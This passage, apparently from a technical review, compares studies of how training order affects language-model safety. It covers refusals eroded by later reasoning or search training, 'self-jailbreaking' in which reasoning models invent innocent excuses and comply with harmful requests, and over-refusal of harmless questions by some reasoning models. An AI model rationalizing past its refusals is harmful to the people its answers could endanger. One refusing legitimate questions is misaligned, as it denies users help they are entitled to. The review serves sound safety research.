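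The asymmetry in persistence could also arise if order made no difference. Suppose both orders produce the same model, and its scores lie on a straight line between those of the safety-only and helpfulness-only models. If it is 84% of the way to the safety-only model, it is 16% of the way to the helpfulness-only one, so the two persistence values add up to 1. The measured pairs add up to 0.95 and 0.88. The results therefore suggest that safety training had a stronger effect than helpfulness training whichever came first, and they are only weak evidence that learning safety first protects it.

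Helpfulness training may have been too weak to reduce safety much. On its own, it left average helpfulness unchanged, and it lowered Llama's helpfulness score from 2.26 to 1.95 at β = 0.05. Plaut doubts that the training was ineffective in general but has not ruled that out. It did raise the helpfulness of the safety-trained models by about 0.14 points. More effective helpfulness training might have reduced safety more.

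This also changes what the low helpfulness persistence means. Most of the helpfulness lost during safety training was there before Plaut's experiment began, so there was hardly any new gain to preserve. The low persistence shows that an earlier round of helpfulness training did little to protect a model from the safety tax.

The experiment covers one benchmark and four fairly small models. Plaut also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Quadrupling LoRA's rank, which gives it more room to change the model, produced similar safety persistence (0.80 and 0.92). However, Plaut lacked the computing resources to train all the weights.

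### Joint training and the choice of data

Across all models and kinds of training, gains in safety came with roughly proportional losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77 for a straight-line fit). The jointly trained models fell on the same line as the others, although joint training should have been able to find behaviour that is both safe and helpful, because the data contained it. An agent that uses its tools to find out what it needs to know and then acts typically scores 3 on both goals. GPT-5.1, one of the models that supplied runs, averaged 2.35 for safety and 2.54 for helpfulness.

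Plaut suggests that joint training may have had too little data. It had 2,093 pairs from one evaluator and 3,580 from the other, while the single-goal datasets had between 10,151 and 13,380. Joint training made three passes over its data instead of one, but this made up for only part of the difference.

The rule for selecting pairs may have been a bigger problem. For joint training, the better run had to lead by at least 2 points on the average of its safety and helpfulness scores. A run that completes the task unsafely typically scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5 to 2. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5. To beat either one by 2 points, a run would need an average of at least 3.5, but the maximum is 3. The joint data therefore trained models to avoid runs that were bad at both goals. It contained almost no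 pairs that compared a careful success with a reckless one or with a refusal.

Joint training worked much better when the data directly showed agents completing tasks safely. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. They used supervised fine-tuning on 2,199 examples of ordinary tasks, 460 examples in which the agent avoids a hazard such as a fake website and still finishes the task, and 81 refusals. The resulting agent completed 49.7% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark and avoided 66.3% of attacks on OS-BLIND, a safety test. An agent trained for the same number of steps on ordinary tasks alone scored 49.0% and 6.7%, so adding the safety data did not measurably reduce capability.

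Most of the safety gain came from the 81 refusals. Without them, attack avoidance was only 13.0%. The examples of avoiding hazards helped preserve usefulness. When Kang and colleagues replaced these examples with more refusals, attack avoidance stayed at about 67%, but task success fell to 43.2%.

The next stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded only task completion, raised task success to 54.2% and lowered attack avoidance by just 2 points, to 64.3%. This is further evidence that safety can persist in an agent, but the study did not test the reverse order. OS-BLIND counts an attack as avoided even if the agent fails for an unrelated reason, so the avoidance scores overstate how often the agent recognized danger.

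### When later training erases safety

An earlier experiment that swapped the training order had a very different result. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) used supervised learning to fine-tune the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat training. They paired three safety tasks with three capability tasks and trained each pair in both orders. Each stage lasted 100 optimization steps, and they ran each experiment three times.

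The capability tasks were school science questions (ARC) and two tests of common sense (CommonsenseQA and the yes-or-no CommonsenseQA 2.0). The safety tasks were labeling statements about minority groups as toxic or not (ToxiGenQA), answering questions that invite stereotypes (BBQ), and responding well after someone objects to an offensive remark (SaFeRDialogues). Forgetting is the accuracy on a task right after training on it, minus the accuracy after the next stage. The table gives it in percentage points, averaged over the three capability tasks.

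| Safety task | Safety forgotten after capability training | Capability forgotten after safety training |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGenQA | 16.3 | 3.1 |
| BBQ | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| SaFeRDialogues | 2.8 | −0.2 |
| Average | 17.9 | 3.8 |

The models lost more safety than capability in all nine pairs. Training for safety last instead of first raised the finished models' average score on the safety tasks by about 18 points, from 77.6% to 95.5%, and lowered their average on the capability tasks by about 3.5 points, from 69.2% to 65.7%.

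The title's "biased forgetting" refers to uneven losses across demographic groups. After training on ToxiGenQA and then CommonsenseQA 2.0, the model lost about 10 points more accuracy on statements about Muslims than on average.

Some of the forgetting may have been a change in how the model chose answers. In about half of the BBQ questions, the context doesn't give enough information, and the correct choice is "can't answer". ARC and CommonsenseQA questions always have a definite answer. After training on them, BBQ accuracy fell from about 98% to 54.6% and 51.2%, respectively, close to the score of a model that never chooses "can't answer". ToxiGenQA has two possible answers, and accuracy on it fell sharply only after training on CommonsenseQA 2.0, which also has two. The knowledge may have remained in the model, since safety accuracy returned almost to its earlier level when Ung and colleagues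 added a third stage with just 5% of the original safety data.

They offer a more general explanation based on the shape of the training loss. If the first stage ends near a minimum of its loss $L_A$, and the second stage then moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the loss on the first task changes by approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2.$$

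The matrix $H$ describes how the loss curves around the minimum, and $\rho(H)$ is the curvature in the steepest direction. The bound is proportional to this curvature and to the square of the distance the weights move. Training on BBQ and ToxiGenQA ended in sharper minima than training on the capability tasks, but training on SaFeRDialogues, the safety task the models forgot least, did not. Curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting, though across only six tasks.

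The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affects the distance. A higher rate in the second stage increased forgetting, consistent with the formula. A higher rate in the first stage reduced forgetting for BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it for ToxiGenQA. Ung and colleagues think the ToxiGenQA result may reflect incomplete training at the lowest rate, which left the model with less learned to begin with.

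### Why the two studies disagree

The type of training probably explains much of the difference, because only DPO penalized moving away from the first stage's model. Plaut also used the same 72 tasks in both stages, while Ung and colleagues switched to a different dataset. Plaut's penalty in the helpfulness stage therefore applied to the situations in which the model had learned to be careful.

Safety also means different things in these studies. In ToolEmu, it means carrying out legitimate tasks safely, such as checking a record before changing it. In the study by Ung and colleagues, it mostly means choosing the right label or answer, which later training on another quiz can easily disrupt. A third meaning is refusing harmful requests. Later training can weaken this too, and changing the order of the later tasks did little to prevent it in two studies. *Preserving Safety During Sequential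 Fine-Tuning* trained chat models on harmless tasks in six different orders, and harmful compliance rose in every one. On average, it rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for a Llama model and from 52.1% to 68.7% for a Mistral model. *SafeAnchor* (2026) trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and code in all six orders. The final safety score was between 40.5 and 44.9 with ordinary LoRA training, compared with 83.9 to 85.2 for a method designed to preserve safety.

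Refusals do not always disappear, however. In the agent that Kang and colleagues trained, most of the attack avoidance came from refusals, and that avoidance persisted through reinforcement learning. This may be partly because the learning rate in that stage was one fifteenth of the earlier stage's.

Overlap between the goals could also matter. Plaut suggests that safety training may produce a model already close to a local optimum for helpfulness, so further helpfulness training changes it little. That optimum would be only local, because models trained for safety and then helpfulness remained much less helpful than those trained for helpfulness alone. Bhandari and colleagues found clearer overlap between following instructions and honesty. Training on either goal alone raised accuracy on the other to more than 84%, and neither order caused forgetting on average.

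Neither study changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed. A useful next experiment would apply supervised fine-tuning to the ToolEmu tasks in both orders, with and without a penalty for diverging from the earlier model.

### Other order swaps

Order sometimes matters with DPO too. *OrthAlign* (2025) trained a Llama 3 model for harmlessness and helpfulness in both orders. With plain DPO, the average of the two scores was 64.4 when harmlessness came first and 68.7 when it came last. The paper's own method restricts later updates to directions that should have little effect on the earlier goal. With this method, the average was higher when harmlessness came first, at 79.6 compared with 77.3. But there was a trade-off, because each goal scored higher when trained last. Harmlessness was 92.7% when trained last and 88.1% when trained first, while helpfulness was 71.1% when trained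 last and 61.9% when trained first.

Safety training also worked better when it came last in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), which trained models to decline both harmful requests and questions beyond their knowledge. When safety training came first, the models refused harmful requests reliably but lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. When it came last, they learned both kinds of refusal and kept their general ability.

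Order can matter even before post-training begins. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave two models the same safety data and ordinary web text near the end of pretraining, in opposite orders. The researchers then applied DPO and measured how much refusal of harmful requests weakened on three benchmarks. The drop averaged 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 when safety data came last, and 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 when it came first. Both models had seen the same material, so the difference must come from the order. Even when safety data came last, DPO eroded much of its effect on two of the benchmarks.

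The order of examples seems to matter much less within a single mixed stage. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) compared four ways of ordering safety and helpfulness examples during supervised fine-tuning. Random order gave the best separation between harmful and harmless requests in 4 of 15 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

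## Reasoning training after safety training

Plaut's tool-using agents mostly stayed careful when later training rewarded helpfulness on the same tasks. Many developers follow safety training with a long stage of less closely related work on mathematics, code or search problems. This stage can turn a chat model into a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The problems are harmless, and nothing in the stage rewards a refusal. Qi and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data can weaken a model's refusals, as described in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. The measured effects of reasoning training range from almost no change to the loss of most refusals.

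### Supervised training on mathematics

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, fine-tuned eight open models on three sets of mathematics problems. Before and after training, they sent each model harmful requests and had GPT-4.1 score the responses from 1 to 5, counting 3 or more as harmful. Training on arithmetic without worked steps raised the harmful share by 0.9 percentage points on average. Training on MATH500, a set of competition problems with written solutions, raised it by 1.0 points, and training on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, raised it by about 5. The GSM8K results ranged from a slight fall to a rise of 14.2 points for Mixtral-8x7B.

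Yan and colleagues conclude that training on harder problems damages safety more, but they class GSM8K as harder than MATH500 because its solutions take more steps. Most researchers would consider MATH500 harder, so the number of reasoning steps may matter more than difficulty.

A control experiment supports the idea that reasoning is responsible. Training the models only to copy parts of the same problem text changed the harmful share by −0.05 points, compared with +5.27 for training on the reasoning data. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. When the worked solutions took shortcuts, such as looking for confirmation of a first guess instead of checking it, the harmful share rose in all eight models, by about 15 points on average. With the shortcuts edited out, it fell in five of the eight, although it still rose by 29 points in Mixtral.

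Some of the effect appears without any change to the model's weights. Users of the Qwen3 models can switch the chain of thought on or off. The 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to 23.1% of the requests with it on, compared with 7.6% with it off. Testing a model's short answers may therefore not show how it behaves when it reasons at length.

### Reasoning past a refusal

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) found much larger losses in nine released reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On 313 clearly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, the original models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time, while the reasoning models built from them did so 60% to 95% of the time. Yong and Bach set their threshold for a harmful answer at 2 on a five-point scale, lower than Yan and colleagues did, which probably accounts for some of the difference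 between the two studies.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked three of them directly whether the requests were safe, the models correctly classified 95% to 99% as unsafe. In many cases, however, a model noted the danger in its chain of thought, supplied an innocent explanation that the user had never offered, and then complied. This behavior, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking, occurred in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so other causes must account for the rest.

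To test whether these rationalizations cause the compliance, the researchers identified two directions in the internal activations of one model, s1.1-7B. One tracks willingness to comply, and the other tracks how harmful the model judges a request to be. Across 102 examples, a rationalizing sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When the researchers made the model rewrite the sentence without the rationalization, neither score changed by more than 0.2. Artificially raising perceived harmfulness after the rationalization brought back many refusals.

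This resembles the earlier experiment by Ung and colleagues, in which a little safety data quickly restored accuracy that had seemed lost. In both cases, the later training seems to have changed how the model uses its knowledge more than it erased that knowledge.

### Supervised, distilled and reinforcement-trained models

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of making a reasoning model: supervised training on worked reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger one's output. The reinforcement learning models were trained with variants of GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The comparison covers open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average for each type of model under neutral instructions.

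| | Chat model | Supervised | Distilled | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 20.3% | 31.4% |
| Stereotyped answers | 4.9% | 4.5% | 10.5% | 14.4% |
| Correct ethical judgments | 59.1% | 25.7% | 52.5% | 53.3% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 32.0% | 15.8% |

No training method preserved all of the chat models' safety behavior. Supervised training damaged it most overall, and reinforcement learning increased stereotyping the most. Distilled models stayed close to the chat models on toxicity and leaked much less private information, but they refused many harmless questions. Reasoning training therefore doesn't always make models more compliant. One supervised model refused four out of five harmless ethics questions, which makes it no more useful than a model that answers harmful ones.

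The paper's headline figures make the losses look more uniform across methods than they were. The fall in the safety score on harmful requests, from 80% to 20%, compares chat models only with distilled ones. For toxicity, stereotyping and ethics, the headline figures come from whichever method did worst.

The three categories also overlap. Distillation is supervised training, so the gap between those two columns must come from differences in the data, the amount of training or the starting model. The main example of reinforcement learning, DeepScaleR-1.5B, started from a distilled model, so its results include any effects of distillation. The same is true of Nemotron, one of two models that Yong and Bach list as trained by reinforcement learning alone.

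Kini and colleagues suggest that the losses reflect how far training moved each model from its chat version, measured by KL divergence. On harmless ethics questions, the divergence was 410 for a supervised model, 27 for a distilled one and 19 for DeepScaleR, which fits the supervised models' poor results. The match is weaker for toxicity, where the distilled model had a divergence of 357 and DeepScaleR 346, yet average toxicity rose by under 3 points for distilled models and by nearly 14 for reinforcement-trained ones. Long chains of thought also inflate the measure, because small differences at each word add up. A large divergence is a reason to test a model again, but it doesn't show which behaviour has changed.

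### The bound on drift under RLVR

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most optimistic result. It argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety. In the paper's mathematical model, the system first picks one of finitely many paths $r$ through its possible text and then writes the answer. Each path has a fixed chance $g(r)$ of earning the task reward and a fixed chance $s(r)$ of being safe.

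As in the SACPO proof, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the probability of each path by $w(r) = e^{g(r)/\beta}$ and rescales. The average safety of the new policy $\pi^*$ then differs from that of the reference model by

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]\bigr| \le \frac{\bigl|\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s, w)\bigr|}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}.$$

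The covariance measures whether safe paths tend to have higher or lower weights than unsafe ones. Although the theorem is stated as an upper bound, its proof shows that the two sides are equal.

Suppose half of a model's answers to some prompt are correct, and all the wrong answers are safe but only 90% of the correct ones are. The model is then safe 95% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e \approx 2.7$, so the share of correct answers rises to 73% and safety falls to 92.7%. If correct and wrong answers had been equally safe, safety would have stayed at 95%.

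Drift is therefore zero if safety and success are statistically independent, as Cho and colleagues assume. It is also zero if every answer to a prompt is equally safe, because reweighting the answers cannot change their average safety. The same holds if every answer to a prompt earns the same reward, for instance because the checker gives zero to anything outside mathematics, since training then does not reweight the answers.

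If none of these conditions holds, the paper bounds the change in safety by the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the old one. This worst-case bound is often too loose to help. With a very weak penalty, training removes nearly all wrong answers, and the bound becomes $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, where $p$ is the share of answers that were correct at the start. The bound allows a change of up to 50 percentage points for $p = 0.8$ and any change for $p = 0.5$ or less.

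The penalties in the experiments were very weak, with $\beta$ at 0.0001 for the smaller models and 0.001 for the larger one. Even at 0.001, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so safety in the example would fall to 90%, as it would with no penalty. The low drift that Cho and colleagues measured must have another explanation, such as near-independence or training that stopped long before the optimum. Some developers drop the penalty. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) sets it to zero in its reinforcement learning stage, so the bound doesn't apply there.

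### Five safety benchmarks

Cho and colleagues tested models before and after training on 1,418 harmful prompts from five benchmarks. BeaverTails, a broad set, supplied 1,000 of the prompts, and the other four benchmarks covered hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and harmful questions. One classifier judged whether each answer was harmful, and another scored how harmful it was. On average, RLVR lowered the share of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points, while supervised training raised it by 24.8.

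The RLVR average mixes models that had safety training with models that had none. The table shows them separately, with the published rates weighted by the number of prompts in each benchmark.

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% |
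| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no chat training | RLVR on mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no chat training | RLVR, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no chat training | RLVR, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% |

The last two rows account for the entire average improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially answered most of the prompts harmfully, so its result can't show whether safety training survives. In the three RLVR runs that started from safety-trained models, the share of harmful answers rose by between 0.6 and 4 points. The two smaller increases could be due to chance. The increase for the 32-billion-parameter model is harder to attribute to chance, because its harmful share on BeaverTails rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, with standard errors of about 1 point, and its harmfulness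 score also rose.

RLVR was still much safer than supervised training from the same starting model, but it also taught the model much less. The RLVR model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the two supervised models reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On a set of 30 contest problems, its accuracy rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more problem solved, while the supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A model that has hardly changed can be expected to keep refusing harmful requests. A fair comparison would measure how much safety each method loses for the same gain in mathematics.

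### Learning from the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) come closer to such a comparison. They trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then measured how much accuracy the models lost on other tasks, including two safety datasets. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the trained task as much as supervised training on the model's own correct answers did, but reduced accuracy on other tasks much less. The published loss is an average over tasks, so it is less informative about refusals than a separate safety score would be.

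Chen and colleagues mainly credit on-policy data, meaning answers that the model itself produces as it trains. Reinforcement learning only makes some of these answers more common, whereas supervised training can force a model to imitate text it would hardly ever have written, which takes large changes to its probabilities. Setting the KL penalty to zero made little difference, except when Llama models learned instruction following.

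A simple simulation illustrates the difference, using a probability curve with one hump for old knowledge and another for the new task. Imitating examples of the new task pulls probability away from the old hump, and the overlap with old knowledge drops by 0.12. Learning from the curve's own samples moves the new hump into place and leaves the old one nearly intact. This result depends on the curve starting with two humps. If it starts with only one, learning from its own samples causes slightly more forgetting than imitation does, because the single hump has to move.

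Supervised training can provide much of the same protection. Training on correct answers collected once from the original model was not enough, but collecting new ones at the start of each pass through the data substantially reduced forgetting. This takes less compute than sampling new answers at every step.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in a different way. It found that forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task, regardless of the training algorithm. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an R² of 0.96 for this relationship. Supervised training caused as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when its data had the same distribution as a reinforcement-trained model's answers. On-policy training thus seems to keep a model close to its old behaviour without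 an explicit penalty. However, these results mainly concern skills, and the toxicity figures from Kini and colleagues suggest that distance predicts changes in alignment less reliably.

### Are safety and task reward independent?

Right and wrong answers to an ordinary mathematics problem are equally harmless, so the condition for zero drift holds almost automatically on the training prompts. Safety tests use prompts that never appear in training. According to the formula, training shouldn't affect answers to those prompts, because none of them earns a reward. But in a real network, every update on a mathematics problem changes weights that also shape answers to harmful requests, and the theorem does not model this.

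Yan and colleagues found evidence of such sharing. The neurons they identified as important for safety changed more during mathematics training than a comparison group of neurons did. Models also tended to lose more safety when their gains in mathematics and losses in safety were more closely aligned in the same neurons. Two scores may therefore depend on the same weights even if the scores are independent of each other.

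Code is a harder case than mathematics. If someone asks for a malicious program, an automatic test would pass a working program and fail a refusal. Developers can leave such requests out of the training set, but a model that can earn reward only by attempting tasks might still learn to attempt every request.

The conflict is clearest when models are trained to search. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching. The reward depended on giving the exact answer in the right format. Training encourages queries that stick closely to the question because they tend to find the answer, but such queries are harmful when the request is harmful. Over 200 training steps, accuracy rose while the safety of the models' queries fell.

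An ordinary refusal test would have missed most of this. The search-trained Qwen model scored 92.5% for refusal, compared with 91.8% for the chat model it came from. The search-trained model usually turned a harmful request into a search for something harmless, such as the legal consequences. But when a test made the search-trained models search before they could refuse, the safety scores of their queries were up to 69% lower than those of the chat models. Llama's queries were often harmful even when it didn't have to search first. Yang and colleagues describe a training objective with a KL penalty, but the penalty covers only the harmless factual questions used in training.

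### Safety in a few sharply curved directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee et al., 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of how harmless training can affect safety. The effect is puzzling because, if safety depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, an unrelated update should almost never point along them. For a random update in $n$ dimensions, the expected share of its squared length in $d$ sensitive directions is $d/n$, which is close to zero.

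They measure the loss of safety by how far the model's answers to safety prompts have moved from their original probabilities. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, this loss is approximately

$$\Delta u \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta,$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ records how strongly each direction of change affects those answers. The formula has the same form as the one Ung and colleagues used for forgetting. Springer and colleagues add an account of how later training comes to move the weights in the sharply curved directions.

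Their theory rests on three conditions. Nearly all the curvature in $F$ must lie in a few sensitive directions. The gradient of the new task must start out almost perpendicular to these directions, so that training looks safe at first. Finally, the curvature of the new task's loss must turn the gradient toward them as training proceeds.

With $g$ as the gradient of the new task's loss, the change in the weights after training time $t$ is

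$$\theta(t) - \theta(0) = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3).$$

The first term has almost no component in the sensitive directions, but the second does. If $\gamma$ is the size of that component's acceleration, the weights move about $\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2$ in those directions. Loss grows with the square of this distance, so with a curvature of at least $\lambda$ it is at least about

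$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac{1}{8}\lambda\gamma^2 t^4.$$

Doubling the training time therefore multiplies the damage by 16, and tripling it by 81. Safety can look stable in an early check and then fall quickly, even though the training has not changed. If the gradient pointed partly toward the sensitive directions from the start, damage would begin sooner but grow only with $t^2$.

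The law applies to early training and depends on several assumptions. The starting model must already be optimal for safety, though the researchers show that weaker conditions can suffice. Training must follow the gradient smoothly, without the noise and finite steps of real training. Any initial overlap with the sensitive directions must be negligible, and so must an error term that grows with the cube of the distance moved, because at very small $t$ a cubic term could outweigh a fourth-power one.

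Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under their three conditions, but they do not show that real tasks meet the third. Estimating $\gamma$ for a large model takes too much computation. Their main experiments confirm that curvature is concentrated in a few directions and test whether updates that overlap with those directions do more harm, but they do not measure the fourth-power curve.

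The results also varied more than the word "inevitable" suggests. Training all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B on 100 GSM8K problems raised its average harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The same training raised Llama-3.2-3B's score only from 1.11 to 1.38, and its score after LoRA training was 1.10. Overlap with the sensitive directions mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones when all the weights were trained, but not with LoRA. Calculating the overlap also requires the weight changes from fine-tuning, so it can't be used to predict harm before training starts.

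*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a different geometric account. It finds that safety training flattens the curvature and that harmless fine-tuning sharpens it again in the model's late layers. In this account, the model still represents a request as dangerous, but that representation no longer leads to a refusal. This fits Yong and Bach's finding that reasoning models recognize harmful requests and answer them anyway. The two accounts may be compatible, since curvature can be low overall but concentrated in a few directions.

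### Safeguards during the later stage

Developers can repeat safety training after reasoning training, though this may weaken the model's reasoning (a "safety tax"), or they can protect safety during reasoning training. Some protections keep the two stages separate, because the reasoning updates use no information about which behaviour is safe. Others add a safety objective to those updates, so the model learns safety and reasoning jointly in the later stage.

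A KL penalty keeps safety and reasoning training in separate stages, because it protects all earlier behaviour equally. Training on the model's own recent answers also keeps the stages separate. Both methods are easy to add to a reasoning stage, and Chen and colleagues' results suggest that training on recent answers protects earlier behaviour more than the penalty does.

Developers can also remove any component in a safety-sensitive direction from each update, much as OrthAlign does. This is the closest equivalent in a language model to the rover's certified set. Springer and colleagues object that the sensitive directions shift as the weights change, and that curvature bends training back toward them. A developer could recompute the directions from safety data as training proceeds, but safety data would then influence the reasoning updates throughout, so the stage would effectively be joint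 training.

Yang and colleagues put the penalty in the reward. Before search training, they compared the chat model's activations during harmful and harmless searches to find a direction associated with harmful queries. During training, they reduced the reward when a query's activations moved in that direction. Over 200 steps, this kept the queries as safe as the chat model's, with no loss of accuracy and 0.3% more computing. Although the training questions were all harmless, the penalty meant that the model was still trained for safety and search at the same time. The direction stayed fixed throughout, like the frozen critic in DEA-RRL. With much longer training, a model might learn to write harmful queries that the direction no longer detects.

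*SafeSearch* (2025) makes the stage fully joint by rewarding a search agent for both safety and usefulness, with a separate safety reward for each query. *COMPASS* (2026) argues that scoring queries does not locate risks in the agent's other actions. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* also rewards both safety and correct mathematics. Because it rewards safety directly, it depends less on staying close to the model it started from, so it may be easier to train without a KL penalty.

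The joint method that takes the least extra work is to mix some safety examples into the reasoning data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B, starting again from the chat model it was built on, with the usual 1,000 science and mathematics problems plus 50 safety reasoning examples. The new model refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in their safety tests and did as well as before on mathematics and science. In about 37% of its safe responses, the chain of thought still contained a rationalization for helping with the request, but the model did not act on it.

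## Safety training after reasoning training

Developers who worry that reasoning training will erode safety can train for safety last. Any damage to the model's refusals from reasoning training then comes before the safety stage, and no later stage can undo the safety training. Users also get the same model that passed the safety test. But safety training may weaken the model's reasoning.

### The Safety Tax study

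*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the damage in three published 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built from the same Qwen chat model: s1.1, LIMO and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers fine-tuned all of each model's weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses.

The experiments used two kinds of safety data. DirectRefusal pairs every question with the same one-line chain of thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain has long chains of thought, written by a larger DeepSeek model, that consider the request before declining it. The table shows results for s1.1 at each stage. Harmfulness is the share of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts that received a harmful answer, and the other columns show accuracy on contest mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (GPQA) and MATH500.

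| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by more than the reasoning stage had raised it, so the model scored below the original chat model on every reasoning test. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and left the model almost twice as harmful as the chat model.

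For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 15 points in both, while harmfulness fell from 50.7% to 6.3% in the DeepSeek model and from 29.5% to 1.2% in LIMO. SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points and did not reduce its harmfulness, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%. In the DeepSeek model, SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 1 point, or two questions, and harmfulness fell to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the accuracy loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain data.

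This is a severe form of last-stage training because it updates all the weights, includes no reasoning problems, and doesn't penalize moving away from the reasoning model. Huang and colleagues note that their results may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### ThinkSafe: refusals in the model's own words

In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a model on safety data it generates itself. They add an instruction before each harmful prompt saying that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse, then record the model's reasoning and answer. For harmless prompts, they record its normal response. They use the classifier Llama-Guard-3 to filter out unsafe responses, remove the added instruction, and fine-tune the model on the remaining examples using LoRA. This safety training takes place only in the last stage. The harmless examples help preserve ordinary behaviour,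 but the method does not reward the model for solving problems.

The argument for using the model's own text is mathematical. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the model's distribution over answers, $\alpha$ the share of those answers that the classifier accepts, and $p^+$ the same distribution with the rejected answers removed. Any distribution $r$ that contains only accepted answers satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p) = -\log\alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^+).$$

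The first term is the minimum change the model needs to become safe on that prompt. The second is the extra change from imitating safe answers that are distributed differently from the model's own, and it is zero only when $r = p^+$. If the model already answers a harmful prompt safely 20% of the time, the first term is $-\log 0.2 \approx 1.6$. For a mathematics problem, where the classifier accepts nearly every answer, the first term is close to zero. The instruction to refuse moves the data somewhat away from $r = p^+$, because it changes which safe answers are common.

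The instruction is still necessary. When Lee and colleagues generated training data without it, training on that data did not make Qwen3-8B any safer. They sampled five answers per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. A prompt that the model handles safely half the time would pass this test with a probability of only 3%, so the data would mostly cover requests the model already refuses.

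These are the results for the smallest and largest models in each family. Harmfulness is the average over three benchmarks, and over-refusal is the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Harmful, before and after | Over-refusal, before and after | Reasoning, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6%, 37.4% | 5.2%, 6.4% | 45.0%, 44.0% |
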